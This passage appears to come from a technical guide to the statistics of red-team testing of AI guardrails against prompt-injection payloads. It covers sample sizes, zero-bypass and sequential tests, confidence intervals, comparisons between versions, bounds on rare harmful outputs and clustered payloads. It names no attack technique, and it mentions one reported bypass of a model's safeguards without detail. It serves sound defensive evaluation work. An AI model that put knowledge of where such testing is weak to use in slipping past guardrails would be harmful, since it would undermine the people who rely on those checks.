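### Are 30 to 50 probes enough for a low-impact node?

Schneider suggests that 30 to 50 probes give a "directionally useful estimate" at a low-impact node with no further steps below it in the attack tree. At a bypass rate of 15%, the margin formula gives about 13 percentage points for 30 probes, 11 for 40 and 10 for 50.

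With 6 bypasses in 40 probes, the Wilson interval for the bypass rate is 7% to 29%. This is enough to conclude that the guardrail blocks most of these payloads, but not to tell whether one attack in ten or one in four gets through. At the same observed rate, 300 probes give an interval of 11.4% to 19.5%, so 7.5 times as many probes make the interval about 2.7 times narrower.

Published results with 30 trials have similarly wide intervals. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) recorded how often Claude, Gemini and GPT models showed certain protective behaviours in one scenario, with 30 trials for each combination of model and condition. The Wilson interval is 7.3% to 33.6% for a behaviour that appeared in 5 of 30 trials, and 0% to 11.4% for one that never appeared.

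The advice is therefore reasonable if the organisation would make the same decision anywhere in the interval. Six bypasses in 40 are enough to decide if it would replace the guardrail only when more than half of attacks get through, but not if it would act at 20%. A small test is weakest when the observed rate is low, since one bypass in 40, or 2.5%, is compatible with a true rate of nearly 13%.

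### Absolute and relative precision

The margins so far are absolute, measured in percentage points. A margin of 5 points makes sense for a bypass rate of 50%, but it is useless for a rate of 1%, because the interval from 0% to 6% includes both a nearly perfect guardrail and one that lets through six times as many attacks as estimated. If 10,000 malicious emails reached the guardrail in a year, the difference between 1% and 6% would be 500 bypasses.

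McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that for rare events the margin should be defined relative to the proportion. If *r* is the acceptable error as a share of the rate, then *d* = *r* · *p*, and the formula becomes

*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*) / (*r*²*p*)

Estimating a rate near zero takes few probes under the absolute formula but a great many under the relative one, because the relative formula has *p* in the denominator. The table shows the number of probes required at 95% confidence.

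| Expected rate | Margin of half the rate | Margin of a fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,522 | 9,508 |
| 5% | 292 | 1,825 |
| 15% | 88 | 545 |
| 50% | 16 | 97 |

If the bypass rate is 1%, a margin of half the rate gives a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. The "5%" in the 300-probe rule could mean either 5 percentage points or 5% of the rate. If it meant 5% of the rate, a guardrail with a 15% bypass rate would need 8,708 probes.

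Relative precision depends mainly on the number of bypasses found. For rates up to 15%, a margin of half the rate requires enough probes to find 13 to 15 bypasses on average. With ten bypasses and a low rate, the margin is about 62% of the rate. *Confidently Wrong* uses a similar minimum, giving no severity figure for a detector's misses when there are fewer than ten. The tester should still fix *n* in advance, because stopping at the fifteenth bypass makes the observed rate too high on average.

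A relative margin isn't always worth the extra probes. If any rate below 5% is acceptable, the tester doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 0.5% or 1%. The tester only needs to show that the rate is below 5%, which may take far fewer probes than estimating it.

### Planning when the rate is unknown

For an absolute margin, the safest assumption is a bypass rate of 50%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there. At 95% confidence, the formula then simplifies to *n* = 0.96/*d*², so a margin of 5 points takes 385 probes. If the true rate turns out to be 15%, those 385 probes will give a margin of 3.6 points, so the probes beyond the number needed for 5 points still improve the estimate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a study of how language models handle very long texts, uses this worst-case formula to set its number of trials.

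With a relative margin, the required number of probes rises without limit as the bypass rate approaches zero, so the tester has to choose the lowest rate worth measuring.

Previous experience can make a tester confident that the bypass rate lies within a narrower range, such as 5% to 20%. For an absolute margin, the tester would then plan for 20%, since the rate nearest 50% requires the most probes. A 5-point margin at 20% takes 246 probes. For a relative margin, the tester would plan for 5%, since the lowest rate requires the most.

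The range has to come from payloads similar to those in the test. A tester who planned from Llama Guard's 15% miss rate on curated violations and then tested with AgentDojo would send 196 probes, but a 5-point margin would require 382.

A wrong guess about the range does less damage in planning than in the analysis. In planning, it makes the interval wider or narrower than intended, but the interval is still valid for the data. If the tester puts the guess into a Bayesian prior, it can change the result. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for this reason, although they note that a well-founded prior can give narrower intervals.

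When there is no useful experience, the tester can run a pilot, a small random sample whose result sets the size of the full test. Six bypasses in a pilot of 40 suggest a rate of 15%, and at that rate a 5-point margin takes 196 probes. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere in the Wilson interval. The same margin takes 101 probes at the interval's lower end and 317 at its upper end, so a cautious tester plans for 317. The 40 pilot probes can count towards that total if the tester drew their payloads at random from the same set and neither the guardrail nor the scoring has changed since.

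Using only the observed rate is risky when the pilot finds few bypasses. If the pilot finds one bypass in 40 probes, the observed rate gives a planned size of 38, which would mean the pilot was already large enough. The upper Wilson limit of 12.9% gives 173. If the pilot finds no bypasses, the observed rate wrongly implies that no more probes are needed.

Earlier tests of other systems can sometimes replace a pilot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tried this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. A score based on 40 tasks usually varies more from sample to sample if all the tasks come from a few projects. Qiu used the published results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much more, then compared the prediction with the values measured for 119 other systems. With tasks from two, four or eight projects, the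 prediction was within 3% of the median measured value, and predictions based on only three systems were nearly as accurate.

The prediction was less reliable for individual systems. With two projects, Qiu predicted 27% more spread than for 40 random tasks, but the increase ranged from 13% to 37% across the middle half of the systems. Qiu also predicted only the spread of the scores, not the scores themselves. Old results on the same payloads can therefore help a guardrail tester choose the number of probes, but the tester still has to test the new guardrail to estimate its bypass rate.

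## How many probes it takes to show that a rate is below a limit or has changed

An organisation deciding whether to approve a guardrail often needs to know only whether the bypass rate is below its limit, the highest rate it will accept. Showing this takes relatively few probes if the true rate is well below the limit, and a great many if it is just below the limit.

### Tests that allow no bypass

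In the simplest test, the tester fixes the number of probes in advance and passes the guardrail only if it blocks all of them. A guardrail with a bypass rate exactly at the limit *L* passes with probability (1 − *L*)ⁿ. For a confidence level *C*, this probability should be at most 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *L*)

rounded up. A guardrail with a rate above the limit is even less likely to pass. For 95% confidence and a 5% limit, *n* is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the test takes 59 probes.

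| Limit | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a small limit, ln(1 − *L*) is close to −*L*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*L* at 95% confidence. Solving for *L* gives the rule of three: after *n* probes without a bypass, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact version to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that produces no harmful output on any of them has an upper bound of 0.57%, and the rule of three gives 0.58%. The rule is less accurate for small tests. After ten probes without a bypass, it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

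These bounds are one-sided. After 59 probes without a bypass, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper end of 6.1%, and lowering that to under 5% takes 72 probes without a bypass. The one-sided bound is appropriate when the only question is whether the rate is too high, but the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running an agent 10 to 50 times on a task and requiring every run to succeed if the task is safety-critical, but it sets no limit on the failure rate. By the same formula, failure rates up to 26% are still plausible after 10 runs without a failure, and rates up to 5.8% after 50.

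The lower a guardrail's claimed miss rate, the more probes it takes to confirm the claim. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. An article from the software company Karakun quotes Anthropic as saying that the classifier blocks that technique in "over 99% of cases". An outside tester would need at least 299 independent probes using the technique, all blocked, to confirm this at 95% confidence.

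### The risk of rejecting a good guardrail

A pass-or-fail test can wrongly pass a guardrail whose bypass rate is at or above the limit, or wrongly fail one whose rate is acceptable. The zero-bypass formula controls only the first risk. A guardrail with a true bypass rate of 2% is well below a 5% limit, but it blocks 59 probes in a row only 0.98⁵⁹ = 30% of the time, so it fails the test 70% of the time. To pass at least 95% of the time, a guardrail would need a bypass rate below about 0.09%.

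If a test allows no bypasses, sending more probes makes a guardrail more likely to fail even when its bypass rate is below the limit. The tester can instead send more probes and allow a few bypasses. The test needs enough probes that a guardrail with a bypass rate exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. For a 5% limit, this takes 93 probes with one bypass allowed, 124 with two and 234 with six.

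The operating characteristic curve of a test shows the probability that a guardrail passes at each true bypass rate. The table gives points on the curves for four tests with a 5% limit and 95% confidence.

| Probes | Bypasses allowed | Rate 0.5% | Rate 1% | Rate 2% | Rate 3% | Rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 44% | 23% | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 98% | 87% | 55% | 28% | 5% |
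| 234 | 6 | over 99% | 99% | 81% | 44% | 5% |

All four tests are about equally unlikely to pass a guardrail whose rate is at the limit. The larger tests mainly reduce the chance of rejecting a good guardrail. If the developers expect a rate around 0.1%, 59 probes are enough. If they expect 2%, the guardrail will probably fail a 59-probe test, so 234 probes would be better.

A test needs many more probes when the expected rate is close to the limit. With a 20% limit, a zero-bypass test takes 14 probes, but at a hypothetical rate of 15%, Schneider's goal-lock classifier would pass it only about 10% of the time. A test that the classifier would pass 80% of the time takes about 370 probes. If the limit were 15%, no number of probes could show that the classifier was below it.

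Comparing the observed rate directly with the limit does not control either risk. Karakun's article describes Tiberius, an open-source tool that can repeat an attack 35 times and stop a software release if the attack's success rate exceeds a threshold. If the tool compares the observed rate with a 5% threshold, the system passes with at most one success in 35 (2.9%). It would pass 47% of the time if the attack's true success rate were 5%, and 12% of the time if it were 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% requires a lower threshold for the observed rate. In the 124-probe test, that threshold is 2 in 124, or 1.6%.

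The usual 5% risk of passing a bad guardrail is only a convention. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and the system is equally likely beforehand to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. Deploying is then justified only if the test result is at least 100 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. A test with no failures reaches that ratio after 915 probes, about three times the 299 in the table. The number of probes depends on the two rates and the prior odds, so the tester should state them.

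### Stopping when the result looks good

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the number of probes before starting. For repeated prompts, Broadwater suggests stopping once the estimate stabilises instead, and reports that this happened after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. This saves money, but an estimate can look stable by chance. A guardrail with a 5% bypass rate has a 36% chance of blocking all of the first 20 probes. A tester who stopped there because the estimate had stayed at 0% would report no bypasses.

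Stopping when the result is favourable causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester finds one bypass in a planned 59-probe test, then extends it to 93 probes, where one bypass is allowed, and if necessary to 124, where two are. Each test alone passes a guardrail at the 5% limit at most 5% of the time, but this procedure passes it 9.3% of the time. If the tester could extend the test indefinitely, a guardrail exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

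*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed its stated coverage only if the number of queries is fixed in advance. If testers use the results to decide when to stop, the interval may contain the true rate less often than stated. Broadwater's claim that adaptive stopping preserves reliability guarantees therefore holds only if the statistical method accounts for the stopping rule.

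In a zero-bypass test, the tester can safely stop at the first confirmed bypass, because the guardrail has already failed. A guardrail with a 15% bypass rate would fail after about seven probes on average. The verdict is valid, but the bypass rate observed at that point overestimates the true rate on average.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that can reach a decision after any probe. The tester chooses an acceptable rate, here 1%, and an unacceptable one, here the 5% limit. The test uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 5% divided by their probability if it is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each blocked probe multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each bypass multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

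Let *α* be the risk of failing a guardrail at the acceptable rate and *β* the risk of passing one at the limit. The guardrail fails when the ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α* and passes when it falls to *β*/(1 − *α*). With *α* = 10% and *β* = 5%, these boundaries are 9.5 and 1/18. The tester keeps sending probes while the ratio is between them.

Suppose the guardrail blocks the first 19 probes, which lowers the ratio to 0.46. Probe 20 gets through and raises it to 2.3. The guardrail blocks every later probe, so the ratio falls to 0.44 by probe 60 and crosses 1/18 at probe 111, where the guardrail passes the test. If probe 24 had also got through, the ratio would have risen to 10.1 and the guardrail would have failed at that probe. With no bypasses, it would have passed after 71 probes.

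By Wald's approximate formula, this test takes an average of 96 probes if the true rate is 1% and 48 if it is 5%. The actual averages are somewhat higher because the ratio usually overshoots the upper boundary on the last bypass. A fixed-size test with similar error risks takes 153 probes and allows up to three bypasses.

*AgentAssay* (2026) recommends the same method for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse. In its example, the agent should succeed 90% of the time, and a drop to 80% counts as a regression. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109. For the sequential test, the paper gives an average of 52 runs if the agent still succeeds 90% of the time and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. With the stated error risks, Wald's formula gives close to 52 in the first case but about 54, not 34, in the second, so the sequential test saves about half the runs in both cases.

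The saving holds only on average. In the guardrail example, three widely spaced bypasses would delay a pass until probe 191, later than in the fixed test. The tester can set a maximum number of probes and count a test that is still undecided at that point as a fail. This cannot raise the chance of passing a bad guardrail, but it raises the chance of failing a good one.

Sequential testing also needs many probes to distinguish two similar rates. With the limit still at 5%, raising the acceptable rate from 1% to 2% increases the average number of probes for an acceptable guardrail from 96 to about 196. At 3% it is about 490, and at 4% about 2,100. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a lower bound on the average number of probes for every sequential procedure. When the gap between the two rates is small, the bound is inversely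 proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap takes about four times as many probes.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

Wald's test gives a decision between two rates but no interval for the true rate. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every probe. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any point for any reason and still report the latest interval.

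A simple confidence sequence starts from the binomial formula. After *x* bypasses in *n* probes, it keeps every rate *p* for which

P(*x* bypasses in *n* probes, given rate *p*) > 1 / [20(*n* + 1)]

Under a uniform prior, each possible count from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1). The formula excludes a rate only when the observed count is at least 20 times less likely at that rate than it is under the uniform prior. The chance that the formula ever excludes the true rate is at most one in 20, however often the tester checks the results.

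Being able to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. After 59 probes without a bypass, this sequence has an upper limit of 11.3%, compared with 5% for the fixed one-sided test. It takes 158 probes without a bypass to bring the upper limit below 5%. Other confidence sequences that concentrate on low rates can be narrower. Wald's test needs fewer probes for a single decision about a limit, but a confidence sequence is more useful for monitoring a guardrail continuously.

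*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a related method to certify systems made of several AI agents. The method treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the system is too unreliable. If the claim is true, no betting strategy is likely to multiply the starting stake by 20, so reaching that amount is evidence that the system is reliable enough. In the paper's experiments, the method wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time. With the best choice of bet, it is equivalent to Wald's test.

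This method doesn't require the probes to be independent. For a guardrail with a 5% limit, it would test the claim that each probe has at least a 5% chance of getting through, whatever happened on the earlier ones. The method is therefore useful when results from the same server may affect each other, but repeating one payload still isn't evidence about other payloads.

### Comparing two versions

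After an update, the organisation may want to know whether the bypass rate has changed. Both measured rates now have sampling error, so a comparison usually takes more probes than a test against a fixed limit. The tester has to choose the smallest change worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of detecting a change of that size. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of probes for each version is

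*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 95% confidence and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 probes per version.

| Old rate | New rate | Probes per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 15% | 20% | 903 |
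| 15% | 30% | 118 |

With 80% power, the test still misses one real change in five. With only 100 probes per version, it would detect a rise from 5% to 10% about a quarter of the time. Finding no significant difference in a test that small is therefore weak evidence that the update did no harm.

The first row comes from Kaur, who also gives 3,679 prompts per version for a one-sided test that can detect only an improvement. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough to show that a rate is below 1% if no prompt succeeds. But Kaur calculates that it has only 22.6% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. A guardrail can therefore pass a test against a 1% limit even if the results don't show that it is better than the previous version.

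The best way to test for a change is to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is not a good test, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out. Suppose 22 of 432 probes get past the old version and 43 of 432 get past the new one. The Wilson intervals, 3.4% to 7.6% and 7.5% to 13.1%, overlap slightly. But the difference is 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.4 points, so there is good evidence that the rate has risen.

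Testing both versions with the same payloads can reduce the number needed, because payloads that both block or both let through cancel out. Suppose 6% of payloads get past only the new version and 1% get past only the old one, so the rate has risen by 5 points. About 220 payloads, each sent to both versions, are then enough for 80% power. The analysis has to use the paired results, for instance with McNemar's test, which compares the number of payloads that got past only the new version with the number that got past only the old one. The reduction is smaller when the two versions fail on mostly different payloads.

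### Very rare bypasses

Showing that the bypass rate is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 probes with no bypasses, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 299,572. Smaller tests give little information about rates this low. By Kaur's calculation, getting no bypasses on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

Several researchers have tried to learn more from each response by using information from inside the model. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If ordinary sampling finds no harmful response, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero. Their method usually gives a lower bound above zero instead, but it does not improve the upper bound.

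The method treats all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a piece of text is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Once the text on a branch is harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, so the program adds the branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. The program never counts the same answer twice, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer. This lower bound is certain, rather than holding with 95% confidence, provided the oracle labels the text correctly.

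A full tree would be far too large to explore, so the program starts with the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and average the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, over each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harmful answers, and the program favours branches that are probable and close to that direction. The bound is still valid if the direction is poorly chosen, though it may be too low to be useful.

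They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4, and gave each method a budget of 1,000 tokens in the reported comparisons. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its Clopper–Pearson lower bounds were all zero and its upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The new method nearly always gave a positive lower bound, but the largest was about 1.3 in a million and some were below one in a trillion. The upper bounds are high partly because the budget allowed so few responses, only about 12 for a bound of 26.4%.

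A lower bound can show that a rate is above a limit, but not that it is below one. For example, a lower bound of one in a million would prove that a system fails a limit of one in ten million, but it wouldn't show whether the system meets a limit of 1%, because the true rate could be on either side. Showing that a rate is below a limit takes an upper bound, which still has to come from ordinary probes.

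The method also requires the model's token probabilities and internal activations, which a customer of a hosted service usually can't see. It covers a single prompt, while a guardrail's bypass rate covers a set of payloads. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to many prompts for future work. If a guardrail answers only "allow" or "block" and the tester can see the token probabilities, the search is unnecessary because the model's probability of "allow" is the bypass rate for that payload.

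*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability instead of bounding it. The researchers alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely it was under the original. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The estimate is right on average, but unlike the bound from Nazeri and colleagues, a single estimate can be too high. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

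Their experiments show that ordinary tests can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Even innocent rewording could change a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise result for one payload may not apply to a similar one.

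Two other methods address the same problem. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt satisfies a stated safety property. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses survival analysis to predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. Medical researchers use survival analysis when a study ends before every patient has had the event of interest. Similarly, when a test ends before a prompt has produced an unsafe answer, the tester knows only that the first one would have come later.

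## Different payloads or repeats of the same payload

A tester with 300 probes can send 300 payloads once each or 30 payloads ten times each. In either test, 45 probes might get through, an observed bypass rate of 15%. But the test with 30 payloads usually gives much less information about how the guardrail handles other payloads, because a payload that gets through once is likely to get through again.

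### The design effect

Suppose each payload has its own probability of getting past the guardrail. The variance of a single score, *p*(1 − *p*), then has two parts. The between-payload variance is the spread of these probabilities around their average *p*. The within-payload variance comes from the guardrail's own randomness when it sees the same payload again. The within-payload correlation *r* is the between-payload share of the total:

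*r* = between / (between + within)

*r* is 0 if every payload has the same probability of getting through, and 1 if each payload always gets through or never does, as with a fixed classifier.

Repeats average out only the within-payload part. With *N* payloads and *m* probes of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(between + within/*m*) / *N* = [*p*(1 − *p*) / (*Nm*)] · [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

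The first bracket is the variance that *Nm* independent probes would give. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger the repeats make that variance. With ten probes per payload and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 probes estimate the bypass rate about as precisely as 55 independent ones. At a bypass rate of 15%, the margin of error is then 9.5 percentage points instead of 4.0.

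The table shows how many independent probes 300 probes are worth.

| Payloads × probes of each | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 × 3 | 250 | 150 | 107 |
| 30 × 10 | 158 | 55 | 33 |
| 10 × 30 | 77 | 19 | 11 |

The effective number of probes can't exceed *N*/*r*, however many repeats the tester adds. For 30 payloads and *r* = 0.5, the limit is 60. Going from ten probes per payload to 100 would add 2,700 probes but raise the effective number only from 55 to 59.

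To plan a test, the tester multiplies the usual sample size by the design effect. Estimating a 15% rate to within 5 points takes 196 payloads if the tester sends each one once. If the tester sends each payload ten times and *r* is 0.5, it takes 1,078 probes, which requires 108 payloads.

### How large the correlation is

Researchers have measured *r* in several other kinds of LLM test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. In about 80% of cases, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74.

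LLM judges are closer to an LLM-based guardrail. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times, and the correlation between repeated judgements of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgements of one item therefore gave about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements.

A lower correlation can still greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many repeats. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.26 among the 20 runs of each prompt, so its 2,400 runs gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

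At temperature zero, *r* is close to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs, an average of 30 runs per scenario. Treating every run as independent would make the standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the result) about 5.5 times too small.

These values show what is plausible, but *r* depends on the temperature and the payloads, so a tester should measure it on the guardrail itself. In a NIST example, a group of LLMs had the same average score, about 83%, on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the pattern was the reverse. Repeating questions would therefore improve a test of the table problems less than a test of the logic questions.

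### Resampling whole payloads

Suppose in the test with 30 payloads, the guardrail always blocked 20. The other ten got through 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for 45 bypasses in total. The Wilson interval for 45 bypasses in 300 probes is 11.4% to 19.5%. This is too narrow for a claim about similar payloads because it treats all 300 probes as independent.

A cluster bootstrap gives a more realistic interval. A program draws 30 payloads at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all ten results for a payload each time that payload is drawn. The program computes the bypass rate of this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. For these data, the range is about 6% to 25%.

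The interval also depends on whether the claim covers only the 30 payloads or similar ones too:

| Claim | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The rate for these 30 payloads | Keep the payloads fixed and resample the probes of each | 12% to 18% |
| None that fits this test | Treat all 300 probes as independent | 11% to 20% |
| The rate for similar payloads | Resample whole payloads | 6% to 25% |

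Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their programming tests. The interval that pooled all the runs was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also warns against pooling repeated answers and gives a formula for clustered standard errors that can replace the bootstrap. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations for LLM tests.

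The tester can estimate *r* from the same data. The within-payload variance is the average of *p̂ᵢ*(1 − *p̂ᵢ*) over all payloads, multiplied by *m*/(*m* − 1), where *p̂ᵢ* is the observed rate for payload *i*. The between-payload variance is the variance of the observed rates minus 1/*m* of the within-payload variance. In this example both are about 0.065, so *r* is 0.50.

The bootstrap is less reliable in small tests, and the number of payloads determines whether a test is small. With 30 payloads and few bypasses, the bootstrap interval may be too narrow. One alternative is to use the effective number of probes in the Wilson formula. A rate of 15% in 54.5 effective probes gives an interval of about 8% to 27%.

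If no probe gets through, the data contain no information about *r*, and the bootstrap interval has zero width. The safe choice is to count each payload once. The guardrail can't be more likely to block a payload ten times than to block it once, so 30 randomly drawn payloads without a bypass give a 95% upper bound of 9.5%. The bound for 300 independent probes would be 1.0%.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the overall rate and a separate difficulty for each item. In NIST's tests, this model gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies, and these are hard to check with only 30 payloads.

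### When repeats are worth sending

If new payloads cost nothing, the most precise estimate of the bypass rate comes from sending each one once. Repeats can still make sense when payloads are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one and check that it would work without the guardrail. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of probes per payload that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. In terms of *r*, it is

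*m* = √[((1 − *r*)/*r*) · (cost of a payload / cost of a probe)]

With *r* = 0.5 and a payload that costs 25 times as much as a probe, the best number of probes per payload is five. In the programming tests, repeats became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%.

Repeats reduce the variance more in Miller's example, where the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Collecting two answers per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and unlimited answers cut it by two thirds. A tester who can read the probability of each verdict directly gets the full two-thirds reduction without repeats.

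Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeats. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test in which a model's chance of answering correctly varies by question, spread evenly from one third to 1 and averaging two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its score rises to three quarters. A guardrail's bypass rate could shift in the same way.

Repeats are necessary for finding payloads that get through only sometimes. If a payload succeeds 10% of the time, it takes 29 probes to have a 95% chance of seeing it get through at least once. Developers may need to know about such payloads to fix the guardrail, even if the estimate of the average rate is already precise enough.

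A test also needs at least two probes per payload to estimate *r*. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. A tester could therefore send every payload in a pilot two or three times, then use most of the remaining budget on new payloads.

Estimating how the chance of a bypass grows with the number of attempts takes more repeats of the same payload. Broadwater's stress tests, with 100 responses to each of 90 prompts, suit that question. If *r* were 0.5, though, those 9,000 responses would estimate the average failure rate only as precisely as about 178 independent ones.

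### Choosing the payloads

A random sample requires a defined population, such as every prompt injection in three named public collections or every suspicious email the company received last year. The tester should finalize the list before the test and choose payloads from it with a random number generator. If the tester picks the payloads that look most interesting, the measured rate applies only to payloads of that kind.

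There is no list of all the attacks that someone could write. Miller's method treats the items in a test as a sample from an unseen, infinite population. Zhou and colleagues, who took the 100 most recent problems from a website, call it an idealisation to treat their data this way. It is also an idealisation for guardrail tests. The interval accounts for the random draw of prompts from a list, but not for differences between that list and the attacks that will arrive. The best of Young's guardrail models, for example, did far worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

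Payloads usually come in families, which may differ in language, the attacker's goal or how they reach the system. In a stratified sample, the tester draws a set number of payloads from each family and weights the results by that family's share of the population. Suppose 70% of the attacks on the email assistant arrive in the body of an email and 30% in attachments, and the guardrail misses 5% of the body attacks and 40% of the attachment attacks. The overall bypass rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. If the tester sends 150 payloads from each family and forgets to weight the results, the observed rate will be about 22.5%.

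With 210 email payloads and 90 attachment payloads, stratifying by family reduces the margin of error for the overall rate from 4.1 to 3.7 points. More usefully, it gives a separate rate for each family. An attacker who learns that attachments work better will send attachments, and the overall rate will then understate the risk. Each family needs enough payloads for its own estimate. With 90 probes and a rate of 40%, the margin is still about 10 points.

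### Paraphrases and near-copies

Testers often enlarge a small collection by having an LLM reword each payload. Rewordings of the same payload share much of their meaning, so they form a cluster, as repeats do. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used 300 paraphrases of 60 templates. If results for paraphrases of the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 paraphrases would provide as much information as 100 independent payloads. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles such data by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

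Translations are another example. Miller analysed MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating the 2,500 versions as independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the factor was 3.05.

At a correlation close to 1, ten copies count as about one. This happens when payloads differ only in a name or a few spaces and the guardrail treats them alike. Near-copies can also bias the estimate. Suppose 40 of 100 payloads are near-copies of one text that always gets through, and the guardrail misses six of the other 60. The raw bypass rate is 46%. Counting the near-copies as one payload gives 7 bypasses in 61, or 11.5%. Testers should group near-copies before the test, because grouping them after seeing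 the results would let them choose the more convenient rate.

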